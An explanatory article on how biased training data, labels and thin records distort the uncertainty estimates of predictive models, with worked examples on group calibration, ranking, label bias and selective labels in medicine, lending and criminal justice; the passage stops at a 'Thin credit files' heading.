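# How biases in training data and model design carry over into uncertainty estimates

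## What an uncertainty estimate says, and how it can be wrong for one group

An uncertainty estimate is any output that indicates how uncertain a system's prediction is. It may be a probability, an interval, a prediction set (a list of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability) or a phrase such as "very likely". Doctors, lenders, prison services and other software act on these estimates, for example by treating patients above a certain risk or passing a case to a person when the system's confidence is low. The system computes the estimate from the same data as the prediction, and usually with the same model, so a bias in the data or the model can affect both. The bias may not affect everyone equally, so an estimate can be about right for a population as a whole but far off for some of the people in it.

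A simple example is the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023. They turn about ten facts about a patient, such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure, into a probability of cardiovascular disease within ten years. Race is not an input. The equations come from the records of 3.2 million adults, 3% of whom were Asian, according to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 542,848 members of a Californian health system and compared each group's average predicted risk with its rate of heart attack, stroke, coronary death and heart failure over the next ten years. A ratio of 1 means the average predicted risk matched the observed rate. The last column gives the chance that, of two people, the one who fell ill sooner had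 the higher predicted risk.

| Group | Predicted ÷ observed, base equation | Predicted ÷ observed, full equation | Correct ordering, base equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.764 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.757 |
| Asian, all | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.806 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.760 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.748 |
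| Vietnamese | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.738 |

The base equation predicted 84 events for every 100 that occurred among White adults, and 139 for every 100 among Korean adults. It ranked Chinese adults by risk more accurately than adults in any other group, but overstated their risk by 29%. The full equation adds a blood-sugar test, a kidney test and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, where available. With those inputs, it predicted close to 100 events for every 100 that occurred among Asian adults, but its prediction for White adults fell to 63 per 100.

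Au and colleagues call these errors modest, but results differ in other cohorts. In a cohort of 298,276 patients, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* found calibration close to ideal in most groups for the narrower outcome of atherosclerotic disease. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* cites validations in which the equations underestimated risk for Black patients, veterans and people with Medicaid or no insurance. It proposes that this is partly because PREVENT groups other causes of death (cancer, overdose, suicide and injury) into a single category, although their mix differs between populations. So the size and even the direction of a group's error depend on both the formula and where people use it.

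### Calibration overall and calibration within a group

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that an event given a probability of 70% happens in about 70% of cases. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) writes this as E[Y | ŝ = s] = s for every value s, where ŝ is the predicted risk and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Within-group calibration applies the same condition to each group separately: E[Y | ŝ = s, Z = z] = s, where Z is the group. A model that is calibrated within every group is also calibrated overall, but a model can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated within groups, as a small worked example shows.

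Suppose a model outputs a risk of 0.30 for 1,000 people. Of these, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B.

| | People | Score | People with the outcome | Actual rate | Error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 0.30 | 160 | 20% | 10 points too high |
| Group B | 200 | 0.30 | 140 | 70% | 40 points too low |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 | 30% | none |

The score is perfectly calibrated on average, but it is wrong for every person once their group is known. The small overstatement for 800 people cancels the large understatement for 200, so the pooled figures don't show either error. For the errors to cancel, the smaller group must have the larger error. The average calibration also depends on the mix of groups. In a clinic where A and B each make up half the patients, 45% would have the outcome, and the same score would be 15 points too low overall.

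Confidence is the probability a system assigns to the answer it gives, which can differ from the risk it estimates. If the estimated risk is 0.30, the natural answer is "no", with a confidence of 0.70. That answer is right for 80% of group A and 30% of group B, so the same confidence is too low for group A (underconfident) and much too high for group B (overconfident).

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts cases into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

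ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling, but errors within a bin can still cancel because the formula averages over the bin before taking the absolute value. All 1,000 people in the example fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. The ECE is 0.10 for group A alone and 0.40 for group B alone.

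Real models show the pattern in milder form. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports the average confidence and accuracy of XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, for 12 groups defined by ethnicity and education. Average confidence varied little between groups, from 0.559 to 0.582, while accuracy ranged from 0.443 to 0.548. The model was overconfident by 2 points for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education and by 12 points for Hispanic college graduates. Someone who saw only the confidence figures would have thought the model served both groups equally well. Errors can also go in opposite directions for different groups. For a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients, *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports calibration gaps of +2.4 points for Black patients and −3.0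 points for patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown.

A model can also be miscalibrated for groups that aren't defined by demographics. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort cases into "pockets", sets of people whose features predict the outcome in a similar way, and test the average error in each. On synthetic data based on a US algorithm that selects patients for extra care, they found no detectable error overall, but the score understated illness in a pocket with a third of the patient-years and overstated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in the understated pocket, and a gap between Black and White patients remained inside it. Modenesi and colleagues separate these two findings because they call for different responses. Comparing group averages alone can't show whether a group fares badly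 because many of its members are in a pocket where the model errs for everyone, or because the model errs differently for people who are otherwise alike.

The size of the error matters as well as its presence. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration within groups by how much outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score, giving more weight to scores that both groups often receive. The reasoning is that anyone who objects to a small difference should object more to a large one. In the worked example, the difference at a score of 0.30 is 50 percentage points.

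### Ranking quality

Many uses of confidence scores depend only on how the scores rank the answers. For example, a clinic that can review 50 scans a day needs to find the 50 with the lowest confidence, whatever the exact values. Ranking quality is usually measured as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Medical and criminal-justice studies apply the same measure to risk scores, where it is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not.

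A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can rank them well while being poorly calibrated. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its ECE is near zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence, which therefore can't help a user decide which answers to check. Conversely, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model preserves their order, and so the AUROC, but makes each forecast half what it should be.

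A good AUROC for each group is therefore weak reassurance, because AUROC ignores the level of the scores and cannot reveal whether they overstate risk. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the melanoma detector that won a 2020 competition reached an AUROC of 0.949, but that it and its nearest rivals often overstated risk and had calibration problems on new data.

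PATTERN, the tool the US federal prison service uses to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, varies by racial group in both how well it ranks people by risk and how closely its scores match their actual risk. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 35,136 men for three years after their release. Of the five groups, the general score ranked risk most accurately among Asian men, with an AUROC of 0.860 against 0.799 for White men. But at the same score, Asian men were about 9 percentage points less likely than White men to return to custody or face a new arrest, so the tool overpredicted their risk relative to White men. For Native American men, the AUROC was 0.734, and at the same score they were about 12.5 points more likely than White men to reoffend by that measure. For Black men, the tool overpredicted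 general reoffending relative to White men but underpredicted violent reoffending by nearly 5 points.

### Randomness in the outcome and gaps in knowledge

A forecast of 50% can mean that the event is as random as a coin toss, or that the model has learned too little to give a better forecast. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from randomness in the outcome that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. The second, called epistemic, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

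To estimate the two, researchers compare several models. They may train an ensemble (several models trained separately, whose disagreement is read as uncertainty). Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, instead use a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a distribution and every draw from those distributions yields a slightly different model. The variance of the outcome y then splits into two parts:

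Var(y) = E[Var(y given model)] + Var(E[y given model])

The total variance of an ensemble's forecast can be split into two parts. The randomness that remains within each model's forecast, averaged over the models, serves as the aleatoric part. The spread of the forecasts from model to model serves as the epistemic part. For a yes-or-no outcome, a model with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p) to the aleatoric average. If ten models all output 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If five output 0.1 and five output 0.9, the average forecast is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. More data would be likely to help only in the second case.

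The arithmetic is exact, but what counts as randomness depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin as an example. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring another feature can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-part view contains contradictions.

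This matters when comparing groups. In the example of the 1,000 people, if an ensemble's inputs do not separate group A from group B, every member outputs 0.30 given enough data. The variance is then 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, all of it classed as aleatoric because the members agree. Adding group membership to the inputs lowers the average variance to 0.17. The other 0.04 came from the difference between the groups and had been counted as chance. Worse, the true variance in group B is 0.70 × 0.30, which is also 0.21, so without group membership the ensemble gets the amount of uncertainty in group B exactly right while its forecast favours the less likely outcome.

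### Three faults with different repairs

A group may get worse uncertainty estimates than others because its probabilities are too high or too low, because the system ranks its cases badly, or because less is known about the group and the estimates are correctly wide. These often occur together but need different fixes.

Probabilities that are too high or too low can in principle be corrected by changing the numbers. If outcomes for group B are on record, one can replace its score of 0.30 with 0.70. Fixing bad ranking requires a better signal because, as Grimbly points out, any correction that keeps the cases in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. In the example, scores of 0.20 for A and 0.70 for B would raise AUROC across all 1,000 people from 0.50 to 0.69, but it would stay at 0.50 within each group because everyone in the group would still share one score. Grimbly reports a ranking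 gap of this kind in language models on a multiple-choice test, with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages.

An interval can be wider for one group than for another without being wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a rate of 20% for two groups, using 5,000 records for one and 50 for the other. The usual 95% interval extends about 1 percentage point either side of the estimate for the large group and about 11 for the small one. The second interval is wider because it is based on fewer records, and collecting more would narrow it. Analysts can check such intervals by their coverage, which is the share that contain the true value. If coverage is 95% in both groups, the extra width is justified.

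Kuzucu and colleagues propose calling a model fair when its uncertainty is the same across groups. They show that a model can pass the usual fairness tests on its predictions but fail this one, and that the type of uncertainty can hint at whether a group suffers from too little data or from noisy data. The measure is useful for diagnosis but seems risky as a target, since a developer could meet it by narrowing the justifiably wide interval for the group with 50 records without learning anything more about that group. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) make a better distinction, between genuine uncertainty and miscalibration, which they treat as a correctable modelling failure.

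### Carrying a bias over and amplifying it

All the cases so far show bias carrying over from the data or the model into the uncertainty estimate. Amplification is a stronger claim, because it means that a gap between groups is larger when people or software use the estimate than when they do not. The PREVENT ratios cannot establish amplification because they compare forecasts with events. Showing it would require comparing treatment or health in each group with and without the calculator. Doctors' unaided guesses might be less accurate for Korean patients than the calculator's forecasts are.

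Testing whether an uncertainty estimate amplifies a gap between groups requires measuring the gap with and without the estimate in use, for the same people, with the same model and the same measure. Suppose a model errs on 10% of group A's cases and 20% of group B's. If its operator withholds the least confident predictions, and errors among the rest fall to 4% and 18%, both groups see fewer errors, but the gap has been amplified from 10 points to 14. Had the rates fallen to 5% and 10%, the gap in points would have halved, while group B's rate would still be twice group A's. Because the conclusion can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio, evaluators should choose the measure before they see the results.

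A comparison of error rates between groups must also include the cases where the model withholds its prediction. Often a person decides these cases without the model's help, and Sargeant and colleagues note that withholding predictions puts some people through a different process from others. If most of the withheld cases come from group B, its true error rate depends heavily on how well that person decides, and a comparison of only the answered cases would miss that person's errors.

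## Wrong or missing outcomes in the data

All of these checks compare an estimate with an outcome that someone recorded. A hospital's data contain the diagnoses that doctors entered, which leave out illnesses nobody noticed. A police database contains arrests, but many offences never lead to one. Machine-learning papers call these recorded outcomes labels. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that calibration and many other fairness measures assume the labels are true, and that papers acknowledging the labels may be biased rarely measure the bias.

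### What a perfect model learns from incomplete records

Suppose that a person with features x has a true risk r(x) of a disease, and that the records capture a true case in group a with probability s(a). Suppose also that the records never list a healthy person as ill. The chance that someone's record shows the disease is then

P(recorded case | x, a) = s(a) × r(x)

A model given each person's group and trained on unlimited records will output exactly this product. Its ECE is zero and it is calibrated within each group when measured against the records, but the true risk is higher than the forecast by a factor of 1/s(a). Testing on held-out records does not reveal the error, because the same clinics made those records with the same omissions.

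In the following example, the true risk is 20% in both groups, but the records capture 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded cases | 180 | 120 |
| Model's estimate of risk | 18% | 12% |
| Model's confidence in "no disease" | 82% | 88% |
| How often "no disease" is true | 80% | 80% |

A clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% will treat all of group A and none of group B, although the two groups are equally ill. The model is also more confident about the group with the worse records. The error can't be detected from the records alone, because they show only the product of s and r. A recorded rate of 12% could mean a true risk of 12% with all cases recorded, 20% with 60% recorded, or 40% with 30% recorded.

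An ensemble does not reveal the error either. Every member fits the same records and outputs about 12% for group B, so the members agree and the epistemic part of the variance is close to zero. The aleatoric part is also too small, at 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 instead of 0.16. More data of the same kind narrows the interval around the wrong rate. With 1,000 records, the usual 95% interval for group B runs from about 10% to 14%, which already excludes the true rate. With 100,000, it runs from 11.8% to 12.2%.

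The scores rank people correctly by risk within each group but not across groups. Someone in group B with a true risk of 24% gets a score of 14.4%, which is lower than the 15.3% given to someone in group A with a true risk of 17%.

All this assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. If its inputs contain no information about group, it will output 15% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. An analyst who checked calibration against the records would conclude that the model understates risk in group A and overstates it in group B. Correcting the scores to 18% and 12% would create the gap between groups that the check was meant to detect.

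Researchers can observe the effect when a survey records the same condition in two ways. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used a US health survey that tests participants' blood for diabetes and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with it. They trained a model on about 18,000 adults to predict the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Against the fuller label (a positive blood test or a diagnosis), the model understated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. One likely reason is that doctors are less likely to have diagnosed these patients. Including race and ethnicity as inputs removed the systematic errors between groups only when the researchers trained the model on the fuller label.

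### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A label can also have what *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) calls a construct gap, meaning that it measures the wrong thing, rather than measuring the right thing inaccurately as a missed diagnosis does. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It is the algorithm behind the synthetic data that Modenesi and colleagues analysed.

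The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims, excluding race, and predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, together with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

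The score was a well-calibrated forecast of cost for both groups, but a poor measure of illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost has to understate Black patients' illness.

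To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which is unknown when a forecast is made, so retraining is the more realistic test. They trained three new models in the same way on different labels, again without race as an input, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

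| Label used in training | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

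Doctors, who had the final say on most enrolments, corrected little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The study shows that bias carried over from the label, but not whether the algorithm amplified it, because there was no comparison with doctors who saw no score. The better label, a count of chronic conditions drawn from medical records, still leaves out undiagnosed conditions.

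*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and that the model would have passed too, despite its fault.

### Later work on the choice of label

The choice of inputs can worsen the errors caused by a poor label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. But the same policing also makes a new arrest more likely. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour itself, adding it to a model that predicts arrests will raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend. For models in which the added input has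 a linear effect, the paper proves that one should leave the input out if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data. One model predicted cost from 150 inputs, and a simpler one used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the simpler model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. More inputs can help when the outcome is sound, as they did in PREVENT's forecasts for Asian adults. When the label is biased, extra inputs leave less of its variation unexplained, so the model's uncertainty estimate can shrink while its error about the true outcome grows.

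*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped varying shares of labels in experiments and found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than the better-known problem of leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data. Label bias particularly affected the share of that group's true cases that the model found.

Choosing a label that seems better can also introduce a new inequality. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe a lung-cancer model that predicts the years of life a person would gain from screening, which seems closer to what a doctor wants to know than the chance of cancer that other models predict. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, for reasons that include income and where they live, so these disadvantages may lower the model's estimate of how much they would benefit.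 Better records would not settle which label is right, because the disagreement is about what screening is for.

### Missed diagnoses in medical data

Medical models often treat a patient without a test result as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) define the illness by laboratory results, so untested patients count as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) analyses the effects of doctors testing one group less than another. In the notation above, s(a) becomes the chance that an ill person in group a gets a test.

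They distinguish undertesting, where one group gets fewer tests at the same risk, from a difference in testing rates that may simply reflect a difference in risk. Undertesting biases the labels only if some of the untested people are ill. Even then, the model ranks both groups equally well if they have the same features and the same link between features and disease, because it cannot tell them apart. If one group is at higher risk, undertesting that group can create a gap in ranking quality, but under the assumptions of their proof, undertesting the lower-risk group does not. These results apply only to ranking. If the model understates a group's risk, doctors who follow it will order even fewer tests for that group, which will make the next round of labels worse.

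There is good evidence that medical imaging models miss disease more often in some groups, but less evidence about how much of this comes from the labels. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers consistently under-diagnosed under-served patients across large chest X-ray datasets. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer type of model marked sick women as having no finding at rates that differed by around 20% between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both studies compare the model's output with recorded findings. If the original reader also missed an illness, the model's miss would count as a correct negative, so these figures cannot measure under-diagnosis in the labels.

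*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) isolates the effect of label errors by introducing them deliberately. For several imaging datasets, it relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean data. Where a classifier could not easily use the images to tell the two groups apart (an AUROC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model learned the correct pattern from the other group. Where the groups were easier to separate, the under-diagnosed group lost more accuracy. The effect of the errors depends on group information, as in the worked example.

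*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' uncertainty in CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, did not fall disproportionately on any subgroup, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major contributor to the differences between groups. This is evidence against one source of label error, but a radiologist who misses a finding is usually not uncertain about it. The miss is recorded as a negative, so a count of uncertain labels would not include it.

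### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes outcomes are missing because a past decision determined whose outcome anyone could see. This is called the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on release only if a judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and financial auditing. Thin credit files are a different problem, in which the lender knows little about the applicant to begin with.

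The overall rate of default among applicants with the same features has two parts:

P(default) = P(approved) × P(default | approved) + P(refused) × P(default | refused)

The lender never observes the last term. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants who look alike on paper, and 60 of them default. A model trained on these loans will predict a 10% default rate for all 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 2.4 percentage points either side. The true rate is 6% if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 46% if all of them would have. The interval accounts only for chance variation among the approved loans.

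A forecast of 10% would be right for everyone if loan officers had used only information in the data, because refused and approved applicants who look alike would then carry the same risk. If the officers also saw something not in the data, such as a recent job loss, the refused applicants might default at a rate of 30%, and the overall rate would be 18%. The models in an ensemble may give different forecasts for applicants unlike any in the training data, but there is no reason to expect their forecasts to differ for refused applicants who look just like approved ones.

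*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that outcomes are never observed for some people, because every expert would make the same decision about them. A model's predictions for these people are extrapolations. Methods that use a model's own confidence to decide when to trust it cannot be applied directly to these cases, because nobody can check the accuracy of either the model or the human. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, the data do not determine a model's average error or differences between groups that depend on the true outcome. Lenders commonly fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, a practice called reject inference. Testing calibration against those filled-in outcomes would largely test the model against its own assumptions.

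Another option is to learn from the experts' decisions where the outcomes are missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-maltreatment hotline where outcomes are known only for the calls staff choose to investigate. Every method that used outcomes performed worse than with full data, and a method that combined outcomes with expert decisions did best in all but one type of case. The danger is that if the experts share a mistake, the model is trained to repeat it.

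### What outside evidence can show, and what it costs

The easiest check is to calculate how much label error would overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) did this for tools that predict reoffending, where evaluators can observe only arrests. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, appears calibrated across racial groups, but a noise level of 0.04 in the labels could be enough to make it fail the calibration test for true reoffending. A second tool appeared miscalibrated, and noise of 0.03 could be enough to make it calibrated. The same caution applies to the racial differences in PATTERN's scores, which are based on arrests and returns to custody. This analysis needs no new data, but it shows only how much error would matter, not whether that error exists.

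In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test that also uses existing data. The test checks whether a score predicts the intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. In a university admissions example, the score passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference. In the worked example, a score of 12% identifies group B with certainty, so the score would fail even if the groups' true risks were 18% and 12%.

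Telling those two possibilities apart requires a measurement that does not depend on the same clinics. Testing 500 randomly chosen people from group B would find about 100 cases, a rate of 20% give or take 3.5 points, where the records show 12%. About 60 of the 100 would already have a diagnosis, which gives an estimate of s(B). Rare conditions require many more tests. If one person in 100 has the disease, finding 100 cases takes 10,000 tests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true outcome for a subset even when it is too small to train on, since it can still show which inputs to keep. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the health-cost data, was enough to choose the least biased of three available labels. This method needs few patients, but it works only if a better label is already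 on file.

Audits can serve the same purpose where no laboratory test exists, if the auditors choose cases at random. If they examine only the cases an algorithm flags, they recreate the selective labels problem. Each audit also takes skilled staff time and may still not measure the outcome of interest. Coston describes a UK benefits algorithm that was meant to find fraud but used inaccurate claims as its label. An auditor can confirm that a claim is inaccurate far more easily than that the claimant intended to deceive.

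For loans, the direct remedy is to approve some applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. If the lender in the example approved a random 100 of the 400, and 30 defaulted, it would estimate the overall default rate at about 18%, give or take 4 points. The cost would be the losses on the 30 bad loans, minus the interest from the other 70 borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to allocate a budget for revealing outcomes. It ranks cases by how much ambiguity about the risk of extreme losses each outcome would remove per unit of cost.

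In other settings, the people who could be harmed never agreed to the experiment. A court that released defendants at random would put possible victims at risk, and random detention would mean jailing people to collect data. A child-protection hotline could do less harm by investigating a random sample of the calls it would normally screen out, but this would still take caseworkers away from more urgent cases and send them to the homes of families about whom the hotline had little concern.

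## Groups with fewer, poorer or unrepresentative records

Even when every recorded outcome is correct, a dataset can be worse for one group than another. A hospital may have treated few patients from a group. It may have treated many but know little about each one, because they arrived without test results or a medical history. Or its records may come from a clinic where a disease was much rarer than among the patients doctors will use the model on. People often call all three problems under-representation, but they affect uncertainty estimates differently, and collecting more records does not fix all of them.

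| Problem in the data | Uncertainty that should rise | Would more records of the same kind help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people from the group | Epistemic | Yes | Data on similar groups |
| Little information about each person | Aleatoric | Very little | More or better measurements of each person |
| Outcome rate differs from that of the population served | Neither | No | The correct rate for that population |

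When a group has few records, quadrupling their number roughly halves the width of an interval around its estimated rate. When the features are weak, more records make the estimated rate more precise but leave individual predictions uninformative. If 20% of borrowers with a nearly empty credit file default, a million such files are enough to estimate that rate precisely, but they don't show which borrowers will default. When the outcome rate in the training data is wrong for the population served, all the models in an ensemble learn the same wrong rate, so their predictions are similar despite the error.

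### Equal ability, unequal evidence

Economists worked out what happens when one group's features carry less information long before machine learning was common. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described an employer who sees a worker's test score and group but not the worker's true ability. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, treat the score as a signal equal to true quality plus random noise. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the employer's best estimate of a worker's quality is

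belief = (1 − g) × group mean + g × signal

g = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

The weight g is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The employer relies entirely on the score if the test is perfect (g = 1) and entirely on the group's average if the test is useless (g = 0).

Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1 in each of two groups, but the noise variance is 0.25 in one and 1.21 in the other.

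| | Precise signal | Noisy signal |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Weight on the signal, g | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Belief after a signal of 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 95% range for that person's quality | 0.7 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 2.4 |
| Belief after a signal of −2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Share of the group above a cut-off of 1 | 13% | 7% |
| Share of the group above a cut-off of −1 | 87% | 93% |

An employer who hires everyone with an expected quality above 1 will hire one of the two applicants who scored 2 and reject the other. Both estimates are correct. Applicants from the noisy group who score 2 do have an average quality of 0.9, and the rejected applicant's wider range is also correct. Although 16% of each group has a true quality above 1, the employer hires almost twice as many people from the group with the better test.

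The group with noisier data benefits when signals and cut-offs are below the mean. A signal of −2 lowers its members' estimates less, and more of them pass a cut-off of −1. Poor data therefore hurt a group most when a decision-maker picks a few people from the top, as in admission to a selective university, and can help it when the aim is to screen out the worst few.

Able people can also be underrated when estimates are calibrated within each group. An applicant whose true quality is 2 will receive an average estimate of 1.6 with the precise test and 0.9 with the noisy one. Calibration only requires that people given a particular estimate have that quality on average, so it allows the average estimate for people of quality 2 to be below 2.

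Economists disagree about whether this is discrimination. If employers pay each worker exactly their expected quality, the two groups earn the same on average, because the noisier group's above-average workers lose as much as its below-average workers gain. Aigner and Cain therefore deny that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination. Onuchic (2022) explains in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that the averages stay equal only while pay rises in a straight line with expected quality. If pay rises faster at higher expected quality, the group with the more accurate signal earns more on average. A hiring cut-off also breaks this relationship, since someone just below it gets nothing. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other. Employers who hire only people of above-average expected quality then hire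 half of the first group and nobody from the second.

Phelps mostly assumed that test scores were more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, citing evidence that a US college admissions test predicted Black students' grades less well. They also considered that cautious employers might pay workers less when their quality is harder to predict. They doubted that this could explain the pay gaps they saw, because large firms can spread the risk and less cautious employers can outbid the others.

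If the employer cannot see which group applicants belong to, and the groups are the same size, a signal of 2 implies a quality of about 1.2 for anyone. That is too low for the precise group and too high for the noisy one, so the estimates are no longer calibrated within each group. Noise makes extreme scores more common, so about 14% of the noisy group and 7% of the precise group now pass the cut-off of 1, which reverses the earlier gap.

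That reversal depends on the employer seeing a raw test score. A credit score or medical risk score is usually already a prediction, and models tend to place people with uninformative records near the average. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) studies scores of this kind, which vary less than true ability, for two groups with different average ability. Able people from the lower-average group are less likely to be accepted, even when the decision-maker cannot see which group they belong to. More precise signals for that group can close the gap completely, while able applicants from the other group do about as well as before. Affirmative action lowers the chances of those applicants and only modestly raises those of the lower-average group. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), which models applicants who signal their productivity, also finds that the group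 with less informative signals does worse at the point of approval.

### Thin credit files

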